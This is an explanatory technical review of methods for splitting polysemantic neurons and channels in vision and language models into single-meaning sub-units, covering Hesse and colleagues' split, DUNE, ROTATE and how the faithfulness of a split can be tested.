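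The image patches that activate the two concept channels most strongly also come from one class each. For the original channel, the published figure shows equal numbers of clocks and cauliflowers because Hesse and colleagues picked six patches from the 16 images that activated it most strongly, dividing them equally between the classes where both were present. The figure therefore can't show which class activates the channel more strongly.

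Hesse and colleagues suggest that the shared connections may cause the faint cauliflower patterns in the optimised image for clocks. One could check this by optimising an image for $z_1 - z_R$, which contains only the contributions assigned to clocks. If the cauliflower patterns remained, they would have to come from upstream channels that the rule assigned to clocks alone, perhaps because those channels are themselves polysemantic.

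### All the qualifying channels

They then split every channel in the layer that met their definition of polysemanticity, and measured each new channel's activation as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Validation images | Concept channel 1 | Concept channel 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

On average, each concept channel responds to its own class at roughly the original strength and is slightly negative for the other class. The paper's text swaps the −9% and −21% figures, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

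The three channels reproduce the original exactly on every image, so the percentages in each row should add up to 100 once the residual is subtracted. They add up to 105 and 104, or to 93 and 116 with the figures arranged as in the text, and rounding can't explain gaps this large.

The way the split treats inhibition might change the output. In ResNet-50, the activations that feed this convolution have just passed through a ReLU, so an upstream channel with a negative weight can only lower the total. If it lowers the total by similar amounts for both classes, the published rule can delete it from all three channels, as it did with the water detector. The new total would then be too high for both classes, as it is in the table. Hesse and colleagues don't report the network's outputs or accuracy before and after the split, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

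Inhibition could also explain why the concept channels overshoot. Suppose the water detector contributes −1 to the dog image and nothing to the car image. The original channel's response to the dog image then falls to 6. Because 0 is greater than −1, the rule assigns the water detector to the car channel and deletes it from the dog channel. On the dog image, the dog channel now gives 7 and the car channel −1, or 117% and −17% of the original response. The two still sum to 6, but the dog channel has lost an input that lowered its response to dogs. Comparing absolute values would instead assign the water detector to the dog channel, and the responses would be 6 and 0.

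### How strong is the evidence for separation?

The separation also holds on the validation images, which are new photographs of the same two classes. This matters because the rule makes one choice for every upstream channel, so it could have overfitted the training images. But the method deletes connections according to how much they contribute to each class, then sets the margin to make the concept channels respond as differently as possible to those classes, and the table measures that same difference. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that the two routes into the channel can be separated than that they carry distinct meanings. The method could score just as well on a dog-head channel with separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads.

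The test also leaves out images on which the channel doesn't exceed Hesse and colleagues' 3% relevance threshold. They say at least 75% of the images exceed it, so up to a quarter may be missing, and those are the ones in which the channel mattered least. The threshold is reasonable, because a percentage of the original activation means little when that activation is close to zero. But the missing images might include some that activate both concept channels, such as those with a weak or partly hidden clock.

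The table also doesn't cover images from other classes. In the toy example, an image containing only edges of strength 3 gives a value of 2 in the original channel, the car channel and the dog channel. Both concept channels respond even though the image shows neither a car nor a dog, and the residual cancels one of the two copies. Testing the new channels on the whole validation set would reveal such cases.

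This also makes the residual harder to interpret. Hesse and colleagues conclude from its near-zero activation that it carries very little information and need not be explained. Bağcı and colleagues call it uninterpretable and count it as a drawback. In the toy example, the residual is 0 for both the car and the dog, but only because the shared edge contribution cancels the bias. With stronger edges, it would be as active as the concept channels. An average close to zero could also come from positive values on some images and negative ones on others.

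The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside results for a simpler split, such as one that assigned the same number of connections at random, but the paper doesn't include any. It also doesn't say how many channels qualified or how much the results varied between them, so an average of 114% might describe most channels well or combine clean splits with poor ones.

### Two concepts at a time

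The construction handles two concepts. Hesse and colleagues expect that applying it repeatedly would handle more, but a third meaning starts out in all three new channels. Suppose the toy channel also has a weight of 2 from a boat detector that outputs 0 for cars and dogs. Its average contribution to both classes is 0, so the rule keeps the connection in all three new channels. A boat of strength 3 then gives 5 in the original channel and in each new one, and the new channels combine to give the original value, 5 + 5 − 5 = 5.

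A second round could separate boats from cars in one concept channel and boats from dogs in the other. That would produce two boat channels, and the residual would still hold a third copy with a negative sign. Getting one channel per meaning would require merging these copies.

The third meaning can also end up in a channel by chance, because the rule uses only the ratio between two contributions, however small they are. If a few car photographs were taken at a harbour, the boat detector might contribute 0.01 on average to cars and 0.001 to dogs. With $\rho = 0.5$, the rule would assign boats to the car channel, which would then respond to both cars and boats.

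The method also needs class labels and treats each class as one concept. The channel for "digital clock" contains whatever upstream activity distinguishes photographs of clocks from photographs of cauliflowers, which might include responses to bedside tables as well as to glowing digits. Hesse and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand and tested only one late layer of one network, although they say they could have used earlier layers. A later method needs neither labels nor a residual.

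### The skip connection

The paper doesn't discuss the shortcut in each ResNet block, also called a skip connection. In PyTorch's implementation, it joins the output of the last convolution after batch normalisation. If $s$ is the value it adds, the next layer receives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - z_R + s).$$

The split is still exact, because the first three terms add up to the original convolution's output whatever $s$ is. But they account for only part of the channel's activation. If the convolution gives 6 for a car and the skip connection adds 2, the next layer receives 8, and neither concept channel accounts for the added 2. The channel can also be active when the three new channels add up to a negative number.

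In the last block of ResNet-50, $s$ is the activation of the channel with the same number in the previous block. If that channel also responded to both clocks and cauliflowers, $s$ would carry both responses past the split. One could treat $s$ as an extra upstream channel with a weight of 1 and apply the margin rule to it. But if it contributed similar amounts to both classes, the rule would put it among the shared connections, and separating its responses to the two classes would require splitting the earlier block too. How much this matters for channel 1660 depends on the size of $s$ relative to the convolution's output on clock and cauliflower images, which would be easy to measure.

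## Can splitting work without class labels and on large models?

Hesse and colleagues' splitting method needs class labels, handles two concepts at a time and leaves a residual channel. Bağcı and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that method, removed all three restrictions with a method called DUNE. It clusters contribution vectors, as PURE does, and then writes the clusters into the weights. Their paper, *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, first called the method ELUDe. A revision in November 2026 renamed it and added more baselines, another measure of interpretability and tests on language models.

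Most of the experiments use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Each entry is a unit. In a linear layer, a unit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's units at the same token, plus a bias. This is the same arithmetic as a 1×1 convolution, with tokens in place of positions, so DUNE works the same way on both.

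### From activations to clusters

DUNE starts with a collection of images, which can be unlabelled. Bağcı and colleagues used the ImageNet training photographs and ignored their labels. They count each position or token as a separate activation, so one photograph can supply separate activations for a dog and a violin.

Dreyer and colleagues clustered only 100 images per channel, while DUNE uses far more data. To save memory, Bağcı and colleagues kept two random tokens from each photograph, or about 2.6 million in total. For each unit in their main experiment, they then took the 400,000 tokens with the highest activations, roughly one in six. This sample includes activations well below the unit's strongest, so a less common meaning is more likely to appear.

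For each of these activations, DUNE multiplies the unit's weights $W$ by the upstream activations $q$, entry by entry, and scales the result to length 1:

$$\hat c = \frac{W \odot q}{\lVert W \odot q \rVert} .$$

The scaling solves PURE's problem with the faint dog.

DUNE clusters the scaled vectors with HDBSCAN, which Hamblin and colleagues used to find their terrier and cylinder channel. HDBSCAN finds regions where points lie close together. As it raises the required density, large groups break into smaller ones, forming a tree. DUNE keeps the groups at the tips of the tree and ignores any with fewer than 1,000 members. Points in sparse regions stay unassigned, and each assigned point gets a probability of belonging to its cluster.

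DUNE's minimum cluster size limits which meanings it can find. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, which yield about 2,600 tokens, many of them showing background. A meaning that occurs in only one class would need nearly 40% of those tokens to form its own cluster.

Finally, DUNE takes the probability-weighted average of the vectors in each cluster and scales it to length 1. The resulting representative shows how much each upstream channel matters to the cluster. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, DUNE does not split the unit.

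### Dividing the weights

DUNE replaces a unit that has $K$ clusters with $K$ sub-units. Write $r_{g,j}$ for the entry for upstream channel $j$ in the representative of cluster $g$. A set $S$ of clusters wins the upstream channel if

$$\rho \, \min_{g \in S} |r_{g,j}| \; > \; \max_{h \notin S} |r_{h,j}| ,$$

where the margin $\rho$ is at most 1. In words, even the weakest cluster in the set must beat the strongest cluster outside it by the margin.

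Suppose there are three clusters and $\rho = 0.5$. If their entries for a channel are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the first two win together, because half of 0.7 is more than 0.1. If the entries are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, no set wins. The original weight $W_j$ is then divided as follows:

$$w_{g,j} = \begin{cases} W_j/|S| & \text{if } S \text{ wins and contains } g, \\ 0 & \text{if } S \text{ wins and does not contain } g, \\ W_j/K & \text{if no set wins.} \end{cases}$$

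Each sub-unit also gets part of the bias, in proportion to the average fraction of the $d$ incoming weights that it received:

$$b_g = \frac{b}{d} \sum_j \frac{w_{g,j}}{W_j} .$$

For every upstream channel, the sub-units' weights add up to the original weight, and their biases add up to the original bias. The sub-units' outputs therefore add up to the original pre-activation on any input, with no residual to subtract:

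$$\sum_{g=1}^{K} \Big( b_g + \sum_j w_{g,j}\, q_j \Big) = b + \sum_j W_j q_j = z .$$

As with Hesse and colleagues' method, this would hold even if the clusters were meaningless. The rule also uses absolute values, which avoids the earlier problem with inhibition. The water detector that subtracted 1 from both the car and the dog would have half its weight in each sub-unit instead of disappearing.

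The first version of the paper also requires that exactly one set win, which can have odd results. With entries of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the first cluster wins alone, but the first two also win as a pair. Because two sets win, the rule, taken literally, would share the weight among all three clusters, including the one that hardly uses it.

### The toy channel in two parts

In the toy channel, the contributions are (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1) for the car and (0, 0, 0, 4, 3, 1) for the dog. If each cluster contains only that one vector, the representatives are these vectors divided by their lengths, √15 and √26. Windows, wheels and car bodies belong to the car, and snouts and fur to the dog. The edge channel has an entry of 0.258 for the car and 0.196 for the dog. With a margin of 0.5, this difference is too small to assign the channel to the car alone, because half of 0.258 is less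 than 0.196, so each sub-unit gets half of the edge weight.

| | Original | Car sub-unit | Dog sub-unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| window weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| wheel weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| car body weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| snout weight | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| fur weight | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| edge weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bias | −1 | −0.583 | −0.417 |
| output, car image | 6 | 5.917 | 0.083 |
| output, dog image | 7 | −0.083 | 7.083 |

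The car sub-unit receives three whole weights and half of another. Its average fraction across the six weights is 3.5/6, or 0.583, so it gets that share of the bias. The outputs in each row add up to the original 6 or 7. The separation is slightly less clean than the 6 and 0 from Hesse and colleagues' construction, but there is no third channel to interpret.

A margin above about 0.76 (0.196 / 0.258) would give the edge channel to the car alone. This is a side effect of scaling, because edges contribute exactly 1 to both images but make up a larger share of the car's contributions, which are smaller overall. The car sub-unit would then respond to any picture with strong edges and the dog sub-unit would not, although the original channel used edges equally for both.

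DUNE also handles a third meaning more simply. If boats are common enough among the unit's activations, they form a third cluster and get their own sub-unit. If they are too rare, no set is assigned the boat detector, and a boat activates both existing sub-units.

### Results on DINOv2

The main experiment splits the 768 units of a late linear layer in DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained without labels. Each unit receives input from 3,072 upstream units and is split into eight sub-units on average. Bağcı and colleagues compared the sub-units with several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE), each with eight times as many features as the layer has units. They also included a transcoder, which uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input.

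Their C-Score measures how similar a unit's 100 top-activating images are. For each image, they take the layer's original activations at the position where the unit responds most, and scale them to length 1. Call this vector $e_i$, and let $w_i$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the unit's activation. The score is the weighted average cosine similarity between pairs of images:

$$\text{C-Score} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \,(e_i \cdot e_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j} .$$

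This gives 1/3 for three equally weighted images, two identical and one at right angles to them, because one of the three pairs matches. Bağcı and colleagues report this value as a percentage.

SIM@1, a second measure of how consistently a unit responds to one concept, also takes weaker activations into account. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the layer's activations with each method's reconstruction and recorded the ImageNet accuracy. They also reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in the original activations that the reconstruction captures.

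DUNE raised the C-Score from 36.2 to 64.85 and SIM@1 from 10.49 to 34.09 without changing accuracy. The table compares it with some of the other methods.

| Method | C-Score | Accuracy | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.59 | 84.27% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.56 | 81.26% | 84.75% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.92 | 82.86% | 90.28% |
| Transcoder | 50.36 | 79.63% | 83.10% |
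| DUNE | 64.85 | 84.29% | 100% |

The JumpReLU SAE reproduces the layer almost perfectly, but its features are less coherent than the original units. The Matching Pursuit SAE has much more coherent features but lowers accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. Bağcı and colleagues chose the SAEs' settings by how well they reconstructed the activations and how few features they used, not by coherence, so other settings might have produced more coherent features.

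DUNE's perfect faithfulness follows from the arithmetic, so the C-Score and SIM@1 are the meaningful tests. DUNE also has the advantage of not having to be sparse, which $R^2$ does not show. Most of the SAEs describe each token with about 20 active features, whereas nearly all of DUNE's sub-units have some nonzero value, often a small one (such as the dog sub-unit's 0.083 on the car image) and sometimes a negative one. Anyone interpreting the sub-units has to decide which values are large enough to matter.

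### What the judges preferred

Bağcı and colleagues also used three models that can read images as judges. Each judge saw two grids of nine top-activating images, from units produced by different methods, and chose the more coherent one. The researchers showed every pair twice, with the positions swapped, and took the majority choice.

In the first version of the paper, DUNE won 67% of its comparisons on DINOv2-B/14, ahead of the Archetypal SAE at 62%. The revision added semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF), an older technique that approximates activations by adding learned directions in non-negative amounts, and the judges ranked it first. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with labels, they ranked DUNE first and Semi-NMF eighth out of twelve. Semi-NMF also captured only 67% of the variation on that model, so it isn't a substitute when the network has to keep working as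 before.

The results on other models are mixed too.

| Model | C-Score: original | C-Score: DUNE | C-Score: best SAE | SIM@1: original | SIM@1: DUNE | SIM@1: best SAE | DUNE's rank by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 36.42 | 71.05 | 59.18 | 11.31 | 42.90 | 45.11 | 1st of 12 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 30.06 | 65.86 | 61.41 | 10.10 | 30.24 | 37.23 | 3rd of 6 |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 34.97 | 67.98 | 55.70 | 12.43 | 24.04 | 22.81 | 2nd of 6 |
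| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 9.94 | 32.66 | 30.43 | 18.2 | 18.53 | 32.97 | 4th of 6 |

DUNE has the highest C-Score on all four models, but an SAE has the highest SIM@1 on three of them. DUNE therefore seems better at making a unit's strongest responses coherent than its weaker ones. On the three transformers, DUNE still improves greatly on the original units by both measures.

### How much depends on the clustering

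HDBSCAN's main advantage over k-means is that it does not require the number of clusters to be set for each unit. Bağcı and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with k-means in DUNE to test whether HDBSCAN also gives better sub-units. On DINOv2-B/14, HDBSCAN had a C-Score of 64.85 against 52.67 for k-means, and the judges preferred it. K-means did slightly better on SIM@1, at 35.56 against 34.09. HDBSCAN's C-Score may be higher partly because it leaves ambiguous activations out of the clusters, whereas k-means assigns every activation to one. Both methods beat a random split, whose C-Score of 35.71 was close to that of the original units.

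HDBSCAN still requires a choice about how finely to divide a unit, so the number of sub-units does not measure how many meanings the unit has. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the number of activations or the minimum cluster size to get roughly as many sub-units as the SAEs had features. When they used 60,000 activations per unit instead of 400,000, the average fell from eight sub-units to four, and 95 of the 768 units did not split.

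Changing the settings can also raise one measure while lowering the other. With about four sub-units per unit, DUNE's usual settings gave a C-Score of 62.72 and a SIM@1 of 28.64. That SIM@1 was lower than those of all four SAEs tested at that size. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 gave a C-Score of 58.01 and a SIM@1 of 35.62. Compressing the contribution vectors with UMAP before clustering gave 54.24 and 39.18. The usual settings favour the C-Score, so someone who cares about weaker activations might choose different ones.

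The margin matters less. DUNE tries 20 values for each unit, from 0.05 to 1, and keeps the one for which the sub-units respond most strongly to their own clusters and most weakly to the others. But using one fixed margin for every unit worked about as well, with C-Scores between 61.86 and 64.51 for all values up to 0.95. It is surprising that a margin of 0.05 works, because an upstream channel is then assigned to a single cluster only if that cluster uses it 20 times as much as the others do, so most weights are probably shared. A few highly specific upstream channels may be enough to separate a unit's strongest responses.

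At a margin of 1, the C-Score dropped to 50.07, possibly because the rule requires exactly one set to win. If three clusters have different entries for an upstream channel, the top cluster wins as one set and the top two win as another, so the weight is always shared. But if all their weights were shared, the sub-units would be identical, and SIM@1 should have collapsed too. It stayed at 26.71, so the software may handle such cases differently from the published rule.

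### The convolutional network

ConvNeXtV2-Base is the only convolutional network in these experiments, and DUNE did worse against the SAEs on it than on any other model. Bağcı and colleagues split the last linear layer of its fourth and final stage. The C-Score more than tripled, from 9.94 to 32.66, but SIM@1 rose only from 18.2 to 18.53. The Matching Pursuit SAE reached 32.97 on SIM@1 and nearly matched DUNE on the C-Score. The judges also preferred three of the four SAEs to DUNE.

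DUNE's guarantee was also less of an advantage here, because replacing the layer's activations with the Matching Pursuit reconstruction lowered accuracy only from 86.74% to 86.69%, even though the reconstruction missed 16% of the variation.

Shared weights could produce this pattern. Suppose a unit has eight sub-units, and its shared inputs contribute 8 on many different images. Each sub-unit then receives 1 on all those images. If one sub-unit's own inputs add 5 whenever a dog is present, its strongest activations, at 6, will all come from images of dogs, and the C-Score will be high. Its weaker activations, at 1, will come from images without dogs. Reporting how many weights each sub-unit shares, in this network and in DINOv2, would show whether this is the cause.

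Another possible explanation is that some features are spread over several channels. An SAE can combine many channels into one feature, whereas DUNE only divides channels. The SAEs' higher SIM@1 suggests that the layer contains concepts that DUNE failed to isolate. Bağcı and colleagues also used the same cluster settings as for DINOv2, which may have suited this network poorly. UMAP or smaller clusters might have raised SIM@1 here, as they did for DINOv2.

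Results from one layer of one network can't show whether DUNE is generally weaker on convolutional networks. ResNet-50 would be a natural next test because the last convolution in each of its blocks has a 1×1 kernel, so DUNE could split the clock and cauliflower channel directly. Bağcı and colleagues don't report results on ResNet-50. They also left PURE out of their experiments because it gives no explicit sub-units, and the method of Hesse and colleagues because it needs labels, so it is unclear how much separation, if any, DUNE loses by working without labels.

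### Stability, cost and suitable layers

SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different features. DUNE has no random starting point, but its clustering software adds numbers in a varying order, and the tiny rounding differences can change the clusters. For the first version of the paper, Bağcı and colleagues ran the method three times on the same data and matched the sub-units across runs. Their average similarity was 93.34%, compared with 86.85% for the Archetypal SAE, a variant designed for stability. This test doesn't show whether a different set of photographs would give the same sub-units, which matters more for understanding what a unit means.

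Splitting the layer in DINOv2-B/14 took 26 to 30 hours on a single A100 GPU, or a little over two minutes per unit. Bağcı and colleagues say the code is not optimised and handles the units one after another, so spreading the work over several GPUs should be easy. The splitting only has to be done once. Afterwards, the network with sub-units took about 15% longer than the original to process a batch of images and used about 15% more memory, whereas the SAEs needed at least eleven times the original's memory.

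DUNE currently covers linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. In principle, it should also work on larger kernels by treating each weight in a kernel as a separate input and dividing it by the same rule. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, is harder to cover because its weights change with the input.

On the small language models Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, DUNE again left the predictions unchanged, and its sub-units were easier to describe than the original units. The sub-units did not consistently score higher than SAE features, and their scores depended heavily on the threshold for counting an activation.

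### Splitting language-model neurons

In 2026, other researchers split units in larger language models without using contribution vectors. The method closest to DUNE is ROTATE, which splits a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights without running any text through the model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

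ROTATE measures how strongly a list of weights points towards each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. For a neuron with a single meaning, a few related words tend to stand out sharply from the rest. ROTATE therefore searches close to the original weights for directions that make a few words stand out as much as possible. After finding one, it hides those words and searches again, 50 times in all.

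To test the incoming weights, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each direction, then write some texts that fit the description and some that did not. In one middle layer of Llama, 71% of the descriptions passed, that is, the neuron responded significantly more to the texts that fit. For the best SAE-based method, 49% passed. Unlike DUNE's sub-units, the directions add up only approximately to the original weights. An image network has no vocabulary, so ROTATE can't be applied to its channels without a replacement for the vocabulary.

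*NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's meanings into different descriptions. It gave one neuron in a Llama model three descriptions: access to fields or attributes, certain programming keywords, and function names with their parameters. All three concern computer code, so they might equally describe one meaning in three ways. Contribution vectors could help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the same upstream units drive the neuron in all three cases.

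## How can one tell whether a split is faithful?

Papers on splitting use "faithful" for several different properties. A split can have one without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Output preservation | Does the network still compute the same output? | Compare the outputs before and after the split |
| Selectivity | Does each sub-unit respond only to its own concept? | Measure its response to the other concepts |
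| Causation | Do the upstream channels assigned to a sub-unit produce that response? | Switch them off and see which responses disappear |
| Range | Does the sub-unit have one meaning at every strength of activation? | Examine weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest |

### Random splits also preserve the output

Even a meaningless split can preserve the channel's output. Suppose someone divides the toy channel's six inputs at random, so that one sub-unit gets windows, snouts and edges and the other gets wheels, car bodies and fur. Each also gets half of the bias. The sub-units output 3.5 and 2.5 for the car, and 4.5 and 2.5 for the dog. These add up to the channel's original outputs of 6 and 7, but both sub-units respond to both images.

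Bağcı and colleagues tried a random split on DINOv2-B/14. It had a C-Score of 35.71, against 36.2 for the unsplit units and 64.85 for DUNE, so having more units does not by itself make the top images more alike. The random split did slightly raise SIM@1, from 10.49 to 13.42. DUNE reached 34.09, so about an eighth of its gain on that measure may come from having more and smaller units.

Principal component analysis, a standard way of describing data along new axes, is another example of this. With as many components as the layer has units, it only rotates the activations, so it loses no information and leaves accuracy unchanged. But its components scored 23.38 on C-Score and 9.10 on SIM@1, both worse than the original units' scores.

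### When a metric favours a method

The averages of 114% and 125% that Hesse and colleagues reported for their concept channels measure selectivity directly, but computing them requires class labels. Without labels, researchers usually measure how similar the images that most activate a sub-unit are to each other.

C-Score compares those images using the activations of the layer being split, which favours any method that builds its units from the same activations. Bağcı and colleagues show this with another control. They clustered the layer's raw activations with HDBSCAN, treated each cluster's centroid as a new unit, and used the dot product with the centroid as the unit's activation. These units scored 80.08 on C-Score, well above DUNE, but only 25.68 on SIM@1.

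A high C-Score is almost inevitable for such units. They respond most strongly to activations that point towards their centroid, and vectors that point towards the same centroid also point towards each other. Write $r$ for the centroid and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for the activations on the top images, all scaled to length 1. If their average cosine similarity with the centroid is positive, then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} e_i \cdot e_j \;=\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i \Big\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \Big( \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i \cdot r \Big)^2 .$$

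If 100 equally weighted images have an average similarity of 0.9 with the centroid, their average similarity with each other must be at least about 0.81.

The rankings from the three vision-language models used as judges differed sharply from those based on C-Score. Of the five versions in this comparison, the models ranked DUNE first and a k-means version of the centroid units last, below the random split, although that k-means version's C-Score was 78.57. The paper reports only ranks here, so the differences between versions may be small.

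This bias probably doesn't explain DUNE's lead over the sparse autoencoders. If anything, it should favour the autoencoders, because they take their input from the same 768 activations that C-Score uses, while DUNE's sub-units take theirs from the 3,072 units one layer back.

### Judging by CLIP, language models and people

Using an outside model avoids this circularity. Bağcı and colleagues also embedded each unit's top 30 images with CLIP and averaged their similarity. DUNE still led with 67.98, compared with 65.53 for the Matching Pursuit SAE and 59.91 for the original units.

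Another test is the two-cluster polysemanticity score from SemanticLens, on which a low score should mean that a unit has one meaning. But a unit whose images have little in common can also score low. The JumpReLU SAE's features had the least similar images of any method, at 53.46, yet they scored as less polysemantic than the original units (19.95 against 23.45). This is probably because the averages of the two clusters are similar when the images are all different.

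An outside model also has its own standard of similarity, as the dogs and toy windmills of channel 271 showed, and different outside models can give conflicting results. On DINOv2-B/14, the judges preferred Semi-NMF, but it scored only 55.90 by CLIP similarity, below the original units.

Part of the disagreement may come from how many images each test uses. The judges saw nine per unit, whereas the CLIP score used 30 and C-Score used 100. A unit whose first few images match but whose later ones don't would do well only with the judges. The judges were also told to count a shared colour or texture as coherence, which may carry less weight in the CLIP score.

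The judges can also misread the pictures. In a published example, all three preferred a grid of dogs to a mixed grid. One described the eighth picture in the mixed grid as a roof, another as solar thermal tubes and the third as bamboo. Such mistakes hardly matter when one grid is obviously mixed, but they could affect a close comparison.

People can judge selectivity by looking at optimised images, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that current feature visualisation methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns and artefacts. Dreyer and colleagues warn that people can overlook one meaning of a channel when another dominates. A clean image is therefore only modest evidence of a clean split. The faint cauliflower patterns in the clock image might come from the split or from the optimisation.

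### Weak activations

Top images and optimised images both cover only the strongest activations. Because DUNE shares some weights between sub-units, weaker activations can be much less specific. In the toy channel, DUNE's car sub-unit also responds weakly to an image that contains only strong edges.

A meaning that activates a channel more weakly than others may never appear among its top images. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that in language models, a polysemantic unit's activations for one concept tend to fall within a particular band of strengths. If image channels behave similarly, a meaning in a middle band would be missing from the top 100 images. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their index has this limitation.

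SIM@1 covers a unit's whole activation range. It takes the concept that best explains the unit, uses a vision-language model to estimate how strongly that concept is present in new images, and correlates the estimates with the unit's activations. DUNE scores 34.09, an average correlation of about 0.34. At that correlation, the concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in a sub-unit's activation (0.34²), compared with about 1% for a typical original unit. The vision-language model's errors may lower these figures, but there is still little evidence that DUNE's sub-units have one meaning across their whole range.

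In a test on the small language model Gemma 3 270M, a judge saw four passages that activated a sub-unit and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Under the standard protocol, which includes very weak activations, the judge was right 20.8% of the time for DUNE's sub-units, about the same as guessing. When activations had to exceed 75% of the sub-unit's maximum, it was right 38.3% of the time. The strong activations seem to have a recognisable theme that the weak ones often lack.

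### Swapping image patches

Similarity scores can't show what causes a response, so researchers have to change something and observe the effect. Gupta and Kumar chose ten ResNet-50 channels with a high Polysemanticity Index, replaced the image patch that activated each channel most, and measured the change in activation at that position.

| Change to the image | Effect on the channel |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | +0.15, relative to its typical range |
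| Patch from the channel's other cluster | Significant decrease |
| Patch from an unrelated channel | Significant decrease |
| Patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere | About 0 |
| Change to a different region | No similar increase |

The first row differed significantly from all four controls, so the content of the patch matters. However, the decrease after inserting a patch from the other cluster is surprising for a polysemantic channel. Both clusters come from the channel's top 50 patches, so either should activate it strongly. In the toy channel, for example, replacing the car with a dog changes the activation from 6 to 7. Gupta and Kumar take the decrease as evidence that the channel is sensitive to features from a particular cluster, but a channel that responded to only one cluster would not have two meanings. The surroundings may explain the decrease instead, since a patch from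 the same cluster probably comes from a similar scene and fits in better.

Placing the patch elsewhere is a weak control. A convolution uses the same kernels at every position, so the response should move with the patch, but the test measured it only at the original position.

More importantly for splitting, a new patch can change the activation of every upstream channel, so the test can't show which of them caused the response.

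### Removing an object from a caption

Bağcı and colleagues removed the mention of a cake from LLaVA-OneVision's caption by changing the sub-units themselves. The full experiment covered 2,955 image-object pairs, with 37 kinds of object. For each pair, they asked the model about the object and used gradient times activation to find the sub-units that favoured "yes".

After the researchers changed those sub-units, a language model checked whether the new caption still mentioned the object. They also counted how many of the other objects named in the original caption remained, because a garbled caption would lose the target along with everything else. In one extreme setting, DUNE removed the target every time but kept none of the other objects. The researchers multiplied the removal rate by the retention rate to get a utility score out of 100.

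They tested 45 combinations of how many sub-units to change and how strongly. The fairest comparison uses each method's best one:

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE | 69.14% | 56.25% | 38.89 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.86% | 60.43% | 31.94 |
| Original units | 55.40% | 41.27% | 22.86 |

DUNE did best when the researchers set every sub-unit that favoured "yes" to zero. The SAE and the original units did best when the researchers set their activations to minus half of their maximum. Comparing the methods at DUNE's best setting would greatly exaggerate its lead, because the best SAE scored only 9.47 there.

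The experiment also shows a practical benefit of preserving the output. Replacing the layer's activations with the Archetypal SAE's reconstruction lost about 20% of the other objects, even when nothing was deliberately removed. DUNE's reconstruction lost about 3%, the same as the original network in this test.

However, even at its best setting, DUNE lost nearly half of the other objects. Some of these may have survived under another name, because the researchers matched exact words and would have counted a change from "bicycle" to "bike" as a loss. In one published example, a train became a tractor on a gravel path while its colour and direction stayed the same. This suggests the method can remove one interpretation of an object while leaving much of the visual evidence in place.

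The experiment is weaker evidence that each sub-unit has a stable meaning. The researchers chose the sub-units again for every image, according to their effect on the answer, so a sub-unit could support "cake" in one picture and "dog" in another. Smaller units might also make interventions more precise even if the split were arbitrary. The published comparison omits the random split, which would have tested this.

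### The missing test

Changing a sub-unit shows how it affects the rest of the network. A test of causation must also show that the upstream channels assigned to one meaning produce the response to that meaning. To check this, one would switch off those channels and see whether that response disappears while the responses to other meanings remain.

Write $A_g$ for the upstream channels assigned to meaning $g$, $X_k$ for a set of images showing meaning $k$, and $z$ for the original channel's pre-activation. The share of the response to $k$ that disappears without $A_g$ is

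$$D_{gk} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X_k} z(x;\, A_g \text{ off})}{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X_k} z(x)} .$$

A good split should give values near 1 when $g = k$ and near 0 otherwise. Switching off windows, wheels and car bodies in the toy channel reduces the response to the car from 6 to 0 and leaves the response to the dog at 7, so the values are 1 and 0. With the random split, switching off windows, snouts and edges reduces both responses to 2. The values are 0.67 and 0.71, so the test correctly rejects this split even though it preserves the output.

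One would need to cut only the connections into the channel under study, because switching off a whole upstream channel would affect many other channels. The images should also be selected independently, for example by class label. Otherwise, the test would rely on the same contribution vectors that defined the meanings.

For a single convolution, removing a connection subtracts exactly its contribution, so $D_{gk}$ requires little more than the numbers these methods already compute. $D_{gk}$ would still be informative, because DUNE may share most weights between sub-units. If the inputs assigned only to dogs supplied 10% of the response to dogs, removing them would barely change that response, even if the sub-unit's top images were all dogs.

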